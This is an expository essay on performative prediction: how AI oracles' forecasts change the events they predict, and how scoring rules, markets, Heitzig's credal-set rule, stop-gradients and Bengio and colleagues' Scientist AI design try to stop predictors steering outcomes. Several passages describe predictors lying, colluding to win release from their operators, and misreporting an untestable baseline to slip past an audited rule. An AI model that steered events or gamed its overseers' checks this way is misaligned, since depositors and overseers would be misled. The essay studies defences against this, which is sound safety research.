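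Without the assumption that every predictor knows the truth, a predictor can gain by lying. Suppose the true chance of a run is 0.4 with the loan and 0.5 without it, and predictor A knows this. Predictor B believes that the chances are 0.7 and 0.9, and honestly reports them. If A is honest too, the central bank makes the loan and A expects to gain 2 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.18. If A instead reports 0.7 for the chance with the loan, as B does, the central bank does nothing and A expects to gain 2 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.32.

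So A gains by steering the central bank to the option that B knows less about, much like the last trader in the solar and wind example. Hudson calls unequal knowledge the main theoretical gap, but considers it less worrying when both predictors are parts of the same model, as in the experiments.

Another way to deal with unequal knowledge is to divide the work between two predictors. One recommends an option and receives a share of the result, while the other forecasts the result of that option and receives an ordinary score. As long as the forecaster can't influence the recommendation or the result, neither has a reason to mislead the central bank, even if they know different things. But this gives the first predictor a stake in the result, which Hudson's method was meant to avoid.

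Using two copies of one model makes their knowledge equal, but exact copies always give the same forecast, so each always gets zero. Training can still improve them, because it adjusts one copy while holding the other's forecast fixed. But a more capable predictor might realise that its opponent will report whatever it reports. Every report would then earn zero, so the reward would give it no reason to be honest. Hudson's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each predictor treats the others' reports as fixed.

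The total reward is always zero, so two predictors that maximize only their own rewards have nothing to gain by colluding. They might still cooperate for some other benefit. If a false forecast would lead the operators to release both predictors, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic model, the competition is no longer zero-sum. One predictor could gain 0.605 by exposing the other's false forecast about the loan, but this protects the central bank only if release is worth less than 0.605 to that predictor.

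The designers must also base the reward on the difference in scores, not just on who wins. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2025) proves that when only winning matters, even the best forecaster can gain by reporting probabilities more moderate than its beliefs, however many events the contest includes. But two contestants will be roughly truthful if they are uncertain enough about the events and about each other's ability. A company that tests several models and keeps only the one with the best record is running this kind of contest.

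### Markets with many small traders

A prediction market reduces each forecaster's influence by combining many forecasts. Schitter and Abriola analyse a simple model of such a market in *Mercados de predicción y predicciones performativas*, building on work by Treutlein and colleagues. Trader i has a weight wᵢ, such as their share of the money in the market, and the weights add up to 1. The market's forecast P is the weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and the event then has probability f(P). Each trader receives a proper score for their own forecast pᵢ.

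A trader who changes their own forecast moves the market by only wᵢ times as much. The error formula for a single predictor therefore becomes

pᵢ − f(P) = wᵢ × f′(P) × g(pᵢ)/g′(pᵢ).

If every trader is small, each trader's forecast and the market's are close to the true probability. In the bank example with the quadratic score, a single predictor announces 1, while a market of ten equal traders can settle at about 0.948 and one of a hundred at about 0.907, close to the self-consistent 0.9. The market of a hundred could also settle at about 0.097 or 0.595. A large market removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't determine which self-consistent answer the newspaper prints.

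Schitter and Abriola extend the result for small traders to several rounds of forecasts, where only the last round affects the event. They also point out that if only some of the traders are small, those traders will forecast accurately but the market may not. Suppose one trader has half the money and many small traders share the rest. In the bank example, the large trader can do best by announcing 1 while the small traders report the true chance of about 0.935. The market's forecast is then about 0.97.

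The model assumes that all the traders know f and the scoring rules, which Schitter and Abriola call a very strong assumption. It also assumes that they choose their forecasts independently. A hundred copies of the same AI might all realise that they will make the same forecast, and each would then have as much reason to exaggerate as a single trader with all the money.

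## Reporting a range of values fixed by a rule

Even with a market of many small traders, the newspaper could print either 0.1 or 0.9. Heitzig's proposal takes this choice away from the oracle but accepts that its answers influence people, who consult an oracle to be informed and naturally act differently afterward. Heitzig worries that when several answers would come true, the oracle could learn to influence events through whatever rule picks one of them. The oracle therefore reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a rule that its designers fixed in advance determines which set.

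The reaction function must now accept sets as inputs. Let f(C) be the event's probability after the oracle announces the set C. Announcing a set with one member is the same as announcing that number, so f({0.5}) is still 0.476 for the bank. The empty set ∅ stands for giving no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline. f(C) is always a single number, because a run on the bank has some definite probability even after depositors read "between 0.1 and 0.5".

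### Why a correct range is not enough

Requiring only that f(C) lies in C, so that the range is still correct after the oracle announces it, seems natural but doesn't determine which range to report. The sets {0.1}, {0.6} and {0.9} all meet this requirement, and none of them can be made smaller, so asking for the smallest correct range still leaves the oracle to choose among them. The whole interval from 0 to 1 always meets the requirement too, but it provides no information.

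The test also gives erratic results as sets grow. Suppose depositors act on the midpoint of the range they read. Then {0.1} passes, but {0.1, 0.5} fails because its midpoint is 0.3, which makes the chance of a run 0.246, a value not in the set.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. For any set C, let

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

This is the set of all probabilities that could result from announcing some part of C, or none of it. A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, which means that C contains all of these probabilities and nothing else. One can think of the parts as ways of taking the answer, since some readers may narrow the range for their own reasons and others may ignore it.

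The set {0.1} fails this test if the baseline is 0.5, because the empty set is one of its subsets and f(∅) = 0.5 isn't in {0.1}. For the same reason, every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline.

Unlike f, the operator F is monotone. Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one. A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski then guarantees that F has a least fixed point, which is a strongly self-consistent set contained in every other one. To prove this, call a set C closed under F if F(C) is contained in C. The interval from 0 to 1 is one such set. Let L be the intersection of all such sets. For each such C, L is contained in C, so F(L) is contained in F(C), which is contained in C. Since this holds for every such C, F(L) is contained in L. Applying F to both sides shows that F(L) is closed under F, so it contains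 L. The two are therefore equal.

This argument doesn't require f to be continuous. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies rules that update sets of probabilities directly, and its argument does require continuity. In its counterexample, a rule shifts an interval up by a fixed amount unless the interval's top is close to 1, in which case it shifts the interval down by the same amount, so no interval stays where it is. That rule isn't monotone. With a shift of 0.1, it moves [0.7, 0.85] up to [0.8, 0.95] but moves the larger interval [0.7, 0.9] down to [0.6, 0.8].

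### Building the range from nothing

The oracle can find the least fixed point by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. In one version of the bank example, a printed figure of 0.5 or more triggers the guarantee, which lowers the chance of a run from 0.8 to 0.1. Suppose the central bank looks at the highest number in any range the newspaper prints, and does nothing if there is no forecast.

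1. The only subset of the empty set is the empty set itself, and the reaction to silence is 0.8. The next set is {0.8}.
2. The subsets of {0.8} are the empty set and {0.8}. The reactions are 0.8 and 0.1, so the next set is {0.1, 0.8}.
3. This set has four subsets. The empty set and {0.1} lead to 0.8, while {0.8} and {0.1, 0.8} lead to 0.1. The result is {0.1, 0.8} again, so the process stops.

The newspaper prints "0.1 or 0.8", the central bank gives its guarantee, and the true chance is 0.1. The forecast is correct because it includes 0.1, whereas any single number would have been wrong if printed.

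The process doesn't always end in finitely many steps. In the original bank example, suppose the baseline is 0.7 and depositors react only to the highest number they read. The sets are {0.7}, then {0.7, 0.718}, then {0.7, 0.718, 0.738}, and so on towards 0.9. No stage contains 0.9, yet announcing the whole infinite list would make the chance of a run exactly 0.9. Heitzig fixes this by allowing only closed sets, which contain the limits of all sequences inside them. If f is continuous, so that a slight change in the set changes the reaction only slightly, the process reaches the least fixed point once we add the limits. If f isn't continuous, a least fixed point still exists, but the process may have to continue beyond infinitely many steps to reach it.

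When announcements have no effect, the range shrinks to the ordinary answer. The concert forecast also gets a single number, 0.8, because its baseline is already self-consistent. The rule gives a single number only when this is true. The profit forecast has exactly one self-consistent answer, 10.5, but its baseline is 6, so the rule must report both. If we restrict the answers to intervals, and the company's reaction to a range stays within its reactions to the numbers in it, the report is "between 6 and 10.5". Both ends are useful to know, but there was only one self-consistent answer, so nobody had to choose between several.

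### The founder's range

Heitzig works through the start-up example in detail. The self-consistent single answers are still 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. For a set whose lowest and highest members have midpoint m and lie w apart, Heitzig assumes

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g(m) is the reaction to announcing the single number m. The founder acts on the middle of the range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls the chance back towards 0.4.

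The least fixed point consists of the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered isolated points above it, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The baseline is 0.40, the reaction to announcing 0.40 is 0.31, and the reaction to announcing 0.40 and 0.31 together is 0.27. Calculating on a finer grid produces more gaps, so they aren't rounding errors.

This answer contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The baseline lies below the unstable point at 0.8, so the process moves down towards 0.1 and never reaches the optimistic answers, even though they would also come true. Heitzig offers a second rule that does include them. It gives the smallest strongly self-consistent set containing the baseline and all the self-consistent single answers. For the start-up, that set is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

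Under the first rule, the oracle tells the founder a range of 0.10 to 0.40, and Heitzig's formula then gives her a success chance of about 0.22. Under the second rule, her chance is about 0.41. Both ranges are correct, but asking the oracle under the first rule cuts her chances nearly in half.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A newspaper can hardly print a filled interval with a tail of stray points, so Heitzig also considers a version that permits only intervals. It has a simple answer under two conditions:

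- The reaction g to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the announced number rises.
- Announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the numbers in it.

The least fixed point is then the interval between the baseline and the number that repeated correction reaches from there. (The start-up example breaks the second condition, because ambiguity pulls the founder too far towards 0.4 after some narrow announcements.)

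The bank example fits the theorem if depositors act on the midpoint. Its reaction function falls very slightly for announcements below 0.01, but corrections that start from the baselines used below never reach that range, so the result still holds.

| Chance of a run with no forecast | Range that the newspaper prints | True chance if depositors act on the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.16 |
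| 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.59 | 0.10 to 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.82 |

Heitzig shows that an alternative range, from the baseline to the nearest stable answer, can fail. With a baseline of 0.55, the nearest stable answer is 0.9, but announcing 0.55 alone lowers the chance to about 0.54, which is outside the range.

Heitzig thinks the answers on the far side of 0.6 should be left out, because someone who starts at the baseline and keeps consulting the oracle will never reach them. This is reasonable for an adviser people consult repeatedly. It is less convincing for a newspaper that prints once, since its readers don't go through the corrections and would have made 0.9 come true if it had printed 0.9.

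The construction extends to events with more than two outcomes, where the ranges are regions instead of intervals. If the reaction is linear, the range is the smallest convex region containing the baseline and all the successive corrections, which may spiral in, zigzag or approach steadily. To make the calculation finite, Heitzig restricts the answers to regions whose sides come from a fixed list, much as a newspaper might round the ends of an interval outwards to two decimal places. The guarantees are weak in practice, since for three outcomes and a region that reproduces itself to within 0.05, the worst-case bound is about 3.3 billion steps, each of which must consider every permitted part of the current region.

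### The likeness to Kripke's construction

Heitzig's construction has much in common with Kripke's, though Heitzig doesn't cite him. Each starts with nothing and applies a monotone rule until it stops adding anything, which gives the least fixed point. In both, a question whose answer doesn't depend on itself gets an ordinary answer.

Kripke's stages add verdicts, so the least fixed point is the most cautious one. Heitzig's stages add possibilities, and a set with more members is less definite, so the least fixed point is the most definite answer that passes the test. This difference matters for questions like the truth-teller, to which Kripke's construction gives no verdict. Suppose, similarly, that an event's chance always equals whatever number the oracle announces, and is 0.3 if the oracle stays silent. Heitzig's first rule gives the single answer 0.3, while the second gives the whole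 interval from 0 to 1. The second rule is therefore closer in spirit to Kripke's construction.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) applies Kripke's method directly to probability, aiming for a language that can contain sentences such as "The probability of this sentence is less than 1/2". Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, and that so far a sentence is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. "Its probability is at least 0.3" is already true, because one third is enough. "Its probability is at least 0.7" is already false, because the probability can't exceed two thirds. "Its probability is at least 0.5" is still undecided. At the end of the process, grounded sentences have a single probability, while the liar has only a range from 0 to 1. This range measures what the process has left undecided, and nobody reads it and reacts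 to it, unlike in the example of the founder who finds ambiguity unsettling.

### Beliefs that undermine themselves

Philosophers have a related reason for replacing single probabilities with sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Isaac Levi held that it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement. Campbell-Moore has since applied this idea to people whose own confidence changes what they should believe.

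In one example, you know that if you are at least 50 per cent confident of remembering your passport, you will get on with other things and forget it. If you are less confident, you will worry about it and remember. Every degree of confidence therefore undermines itself. If it is 0.2, you should be certain that you will remember, and if it is 1, you should be certain that you will forget. Campbell-Moore suggests that your confidence can be indeterminate between the two values 0 and 1. If your confidence is 0, it should be 1, and if it is 1, it should be 0, so revising each value in the set {0, 1} gives back the same set.

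This simple method can fail. In another example, a confidence of 0 recommends 1, and any other confidence recommends half of itself. Repeated halving takes every number towards 0, but 0 recommends 1, so no non-empty set consists of exactly the values its members recommend. Campbell-Moore's solution resembles Heitzig's use of closed sets. A set is acceptable if it contains everything its members recommend, and if each member is either one of those recommendations or a limit of them. The set containing 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on is therefore acceptable, and Campbell-Moore proves that some acceptable set exists for every rule of revision.

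This handles cases with no stable answer, but not cases with several. For the bank, {0.1}, {0.6}, {0.9} and {0.1, 0.9} are all acceptable, and the theory gives no way to choose between them. The theory also revises each member of a set as if that member were the person's whole opinion, whereas depositors read the entire range. That seems fair for private belief, where it is hard to say how the world would react to an indeterminate state of mind, but an oracle has to predict how people will react to the words "between 0.1 and 0.9".

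Carr (2019) objects that imprecise credences raise the same worries about arbitrariness that were meant to motivate them. If it is arbitrary to have a credence of exactly 0.3, it may be just as arbitrary to have a range that ends at exactly 0.5. Heitzig has a better reply than most, because the ends of the range follow from f and the baseline. But anyone unsure of the baseline should be unsure where the range ends, and if the baseline is near 0.6, they should also be unsure which range applies.

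### How much choice is left

The rule does remove one kind of discretion because it treats high and low numbers alike, which some other fixed rules don't. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which deals with probabilities for mathematical statements that refer to those same probabilities, picks the fixed point with the smallest first number, then the smallest second number, and so on. A newspaper that always printed the smallest self-consistent number would print a 0.1 chance of a run. If asked instead for the chance that the bank escapes a run, it would print 0.1 again, which means a 0.9 chance of a run. Heitzig's rule gives 0.10 to 0.50 for a run and 0.50 to 0.90 for no run, so the forecast doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

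The baseline still matters a great deal. In the table, moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 raises the true chance of a run from 0.29 to 0.78. If the chance of a run is 0.61 when the newspaper leaves a blank space on its front page and 0.55 when it never prints forecasts, the editor determines the outcome by deciding which of these counts as giving no answer. Under the second rule, the newspaper avoids this problem by printing 0.10 to 0.90 in both cases.

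Somebody also has to estimate f. Heitzig would train a network to predict the event's probability after each possible announcement, and let a separate search find the fixed point. The designers could then score the network's single-number predictions in the ordinary way, which helps because good scoring rules for ranges are hard to find. But each outcome tests only the prediction for the range that the newspaper printed. There are 5,151 ranges with ends in whole hundredths, counting single numbers, so a weekly newspaper would need 99 years to print each of them once. By the interval theorem, the answer depends only on the baseline and the reactions to single numbers, but the newspaper would almost never print a single number under this rule, so it would have hardly any data on those reactions. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

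The rule's reliance on an estimated baseline is also a loophole. A network that had learned to promote a run could predict accurately for every printed range but raise its baseline estimate from 0.59 to 0.61. The search would then follow the rule and print the alarming range. Unread forecasts could in principle expose the error, but estimating the baseline with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,400 comparable cases. So the rule protects against an oracle that picks among correct answers, but not against one that misreports what it can't be tested on. Heitzig's condition that the network learn only from its accuracy, and never from which fixed point the search selects, is meant to keep it from learning to promote a run.

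The range may not help depositors much either. Suppose that withdrawing early costs a depositor £40 in interest and being caught in a run costs £100, so that withdrawing is worthwhile if the chance of a run is above 0.4. The depositor should then withdraw if the range is 0.70 to 0.90, and stay if it is 0.10 to 0.30. But a range of 0.10 to 0.50 includes probabilities on both sides of 0.4, so it doesn't determine which choice is better. A common rule called maximality permits any option unless some other option is better under every probability in the set, so here it permits both. *Should you go with your best guess?* points out that this rule permits a very wide variety of actions when beliefs are severely indeterminate.

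The oracle can calculate a more precise answer than the range it publishes. If depositors act on the midpoint, the chance of a run after it announces 0.10 to 0.50 will be 0.246, which is low enough that each depositor would do better to leave the money in the bank. But printing 0.246 would lower the chance to about 0.195, so the figure is accurate only if the newspaper doesn't print it.

A wide range sometimes reflects a real indeterminacy. The least fixed point is the whole interval from 0 to 1 only if no smaller set is strongly self-consistent, and a narrower answer would then hide that indeterminacy. Heitzig also sees a use for ranges in safety checks, where a system could refuse to act if the upper end of the estimated chance of harm were too high. In Bengio and colleagues' design, one such check decides which predictions to release, and it may have to choose among several self-consistent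 ones.

The designers must still choose between Heitzig's two rules. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision, between claiming as little as possible and treating all the equilibria alike. The designers could choose once, in public, before anybody has asked a question, which would give them far less opportunity to steer outcomes than an oracle that chooses afresh each time. But they would find it hard to choose without thinking about the consequences. Anyone who has seen that the founder's chance is 0.22 under one rule and 0.41 under the other has a reason to prefer the second that is unrelated to its mathematical merits.

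## Training a predictor without rewarding the effects of its answers

Heitzig's rule needs a network that learns only from its accuracy. But the predictor that announced that a bank run was certain also maximised only an accuracy score. Whether such a score leads a predictor to steer outcomes depends on what is held fixed during training in the search for a better answer.

Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true chance is q. The predictor that announced a certain run had maximised S(p, f(p)), in which changing the announcement also changes the chance of a run. The standard of performative stability instead keeps that chance fixed where the announcement put it. In symbols, an announcement p* is stable if

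S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every p.

Announcing 1 fails this test. It makes the true chance 0.946, and with that chance held fixed, a report of 0.946 would have earned 0.898 instead of 0.892. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for a fixed chance is the chance itself, so p* is stable exactly when p* = f(p*). As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, performative stability is then the same thing as self-consistency. (The name is a little confusing, since 0.6 is performatively stable even though repeated correction moves away from it.)

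### Retraining and small steps

One way to look for a stable forecast is to publish forecasts, fit a new predictor to the outcomes, and repeat with the new predictor. With enough data, the best fit to the outcomes after a forecast of p is published is f(p), so retraining follows the same path as the repeated corrections in the bank example.

In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, working with Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

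- The penalty curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the prediction changes.
- The slope of the penalty changes at a rate of at most β as the prediction or the outcome changes.
- The outcomes shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the model, where ε is less than γ/β.

For one probability and the quadratic penalty, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. This is the same as Banach's condition, which the bank example fails.

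*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the warning that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. Weak influence alone does not guarantee convergence. For example, suppose the penalty is the prediction times the outcome, predictions lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a hundredth of the last prediction. After any positive prediction, the outcome is slightly positive, so the best new prediction is −1. The outcome then becomes negative, the best prediction becomes 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

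Most AI training doesn't jump straight to the best fit. It takes small steps in whichever direction improves the score, and the program can work out that direction while treating the outcome as fixed. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. For the quadratic score 1 − 2(y − p)², the direction with the chance of a run held fixed is

4(f(p) − p).

Without the stop-gradient, the gradient has an extra term, (4p − 2)f′(p), which gives the predictor an incentive to steer the event. The factor 4p − 2 is the predictor's stake in the event, and f′(p) is how strongly the event's probability responds to the announced prediction.

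Suppose each step is 0.1 times the direction. If the forecast starts at 0.5, where the true chance is 0.476, the first step is 0.1 × 4 × (−0.024), which moves the forecast to 0.490. If it starts at 0.7, where the true chance is 0.718, the first step moves it to 0.707.

| Steps taken | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.356 | 0.783 |
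| 20 | 0.163 | 0.857 |
| 30 | 0.105 | 0.889 |

If we put the extra term back, the run from 0.7 reaches 1 in three steps, and the run from 0.5 ends at about 0.031. The difference is clearest for a run from 0.55, where the forecast falls to 0.1 with the stop-gradient and climbs to 1 without it.

Small steps also work in some cases where retraining doesn't. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to any self-consistent answer where the slope of f is below 1, provided they start close to it. Their result for retraining needs a slope between −1 and 1. For the self-defeating forecast f(p) = 1 − p, where repeated correction never settles, the small steps above go from 0.3 to 0.46, then 0.492, and converge to 0.5. In the central-bank version, which has no self-consistent answer, they end up swinging between about 0.36 and 0.54.

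### What picks the answer

Nothing in these runs favours either a quiet month or a bank run. As with repeated correction, the result depends only on whether the forecast starts above or below 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the predictor doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point for any goal. It is an advantage over a predictor with its own goal, but depositors still get whichever answer the starting point happens to lead to.

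For a real network, the starting point is partly random because it depends on the initial weights and earlier training data. Chance also affects later steps, because the newspaper observes only whether there was a run, not f(p), so each step uses 4(y − p) instead of 4(f(p) − p). The two are equal on average, so the newspaper doesn't need to know f. But with the step size above, a single run moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, past the boundary, and a single quiet month moves it to 0.3. Smaller steps, or averages over many similar banks, would make the result depend less on chance.

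Ordinary training on observed outcomes already contains a stop-gradient, because each outcome enters the calculation as a fixed number. Treutlein and Hudson warn that other common methods don't. In much of reinforcement learning, a program tries out announcements, records the score for each and moves towards the best. This maximises S(p, f(p)), whether or not anybody intended it to.

One can also judge a series of forecasts without rewarding steering. Treutlein and Hudson compare the predictor's total score with that of an imaginary rival that is given the true chance of the outcome after each announcement. The average gap per forecast shrinks to zero only if the predictor's errors do. The rival has to be scored on the outcomes that the predictor's announcements produced. If it were scored on the outcomes that its own announcements would have produced, the best rival would be one that steers.

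### When selection brings steering back

Developers usually train several models and keep the best, and this selection has no stop-gradient. Suppose a newspaper chain trains a predictor in each of twenty similar towns, and every year replaces the four with the lowest scores with copies of the four with the highest. Predictors that print 0.1 or 0.9 score 0.82 on average. One that has drifted to 0.95 scores about 0.865, so over the years more and more of the chain's predictors exaggerate.

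Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection on very simple learners. One learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best forecast was zero for each. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next round. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then trained a population of learners, repeatedly overwriting the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often learned to make the bad forecast to make the next round easier, and frequent overwriting made this more likely.

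Their other test suggests that training for immediate reward isn't a complete safeguard even without selection. A learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next round. A learner that optimises only the present round should never cooperate. But a learner using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had earned. A weekly forecaster could make the same mistake if this week's forecast usually resembles last week's.

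Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each one left the benefits of its behaviour to its successor. This reduced the bad behaviour to near normal levels in the two simple tests, except in some small populations with very frequent overwriting. It didn't work well on a simulated news site, where selection made the recommender more accurate but also changed the readers' interests faster and further.

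The experiments are tiny, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately designed each environment to include an opportunity to shift the data. So the results are good evidence that an apparently harmless change to the training method can bring steering back, but much weaker evidence about large language models, which could infer on their own how readers will respond.

### The Scientist AI's training rules

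Bengio and colleagues try to prevent steering from arising either directly, through the training signal, or indirectly, through selection. They would train the Scientist AI's predictor, Q, to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed dataset. They would record most texts in the dataset as statements somebody made, not as facts, so that Q learns to explain what people write without learning to imitate their aims.

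Their Requirement 3.28 covers the effects of published answers. The predictor must be able to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

which asks how likely y is, given x, if somebody sets the published answer to q. No training signal may flow back through the published answer, which amounts to a stop-gradient. Requirement 3.36 is broader. Nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice among saved versions of the model may reward or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. This would forbid the newspaper chain's yearly replacements. Bengio and colleagues call training of this kind consequence-invariant.

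Under these rules the predictor has only one correct set of answers to learn. For the bank, that set is the whole curve f, as far as the data determine it, even though the curve meets the diagonal three times. In the central-bank version the curve never meets the diagonal, and the predictor can learn it just as well.

The choice among fixed points arises only when the newspaper needs one number to print. Definition 3.41 then asks for an answer q that satisfies

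q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

A separate program around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, finds the solutions and picks one. Under Requirement 5.19, it must make that choice using explicit, audited criteria. These can include how well an answer satisfies the equation, how well calibrated the predictor is on the fixed dataset, and the predictor's own estimates of harm.

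In the bank example, all three solutions satisfy the equation exactly, so choosing among them requires another criterion. If the designers have specified that a run counts as harm, the program prints 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues would also allow a tie-break that ignores consequences, and Heitzig's rule could replace the choice with a range. Somebody has to choose the rule in each case, but outsiders can read it and argue about it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a network's weights.

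Audited criteria can still have bad results. When no answer satisfies the equation, Bengio and colleagues let the program print the one that comes closest. In the central-bank version, to two decimal places, that is 0.49, which leaves the chance of a run at 0.8, an error of 0.31. Printing 0.50 would trigger the guarantee and lower the chance to 0.1, but the program prints 0.49 instead because the error for 0.50 would be 0.40. The check that withholds harmful predictions wouldn't help, because printing 0.49 is no worse than printing nothing.

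### A test with a moving counter

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, the training must treat two futures alike if the initial assumptions and the past don't distinguish them. They illustrate its effect with a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could push the counter a long way in either direction without making an error.

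Because left and right are mirror images here, a predictor that satisfies the definition must give a step right from position 3 the same chance as a step left from position −3. A predictor that pushed the counter towards 5 from everywhere would break this rule, since it would push right from both positions. But the rule allows a predictor to push the counter towards 0, which means pushing left from 3 and right from −3.

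So the definition excludes some kinds of steering and permits others, depending on which symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analysed how much protection this gives in general. It may give little in the bank example, because a bank run and a quiet month are not symmetric outcomes. They also apply the condition to the training process rather than to each predictor it produces, because a partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors by accident.

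### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training might produce a dangerous predictor by chance, even without a reward for steering. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the harm check in place, raises the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never releasing a prediction. Their Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor.

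Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the honest posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

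The proof is short. Within each band the dangerous share is at most C × R, and averaging over the bands can't make it larger. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones in practice.)

The argument therefore depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. The predictor that checks the chatbot's replies would have to miss the danger all 10,000 times. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of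 them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.
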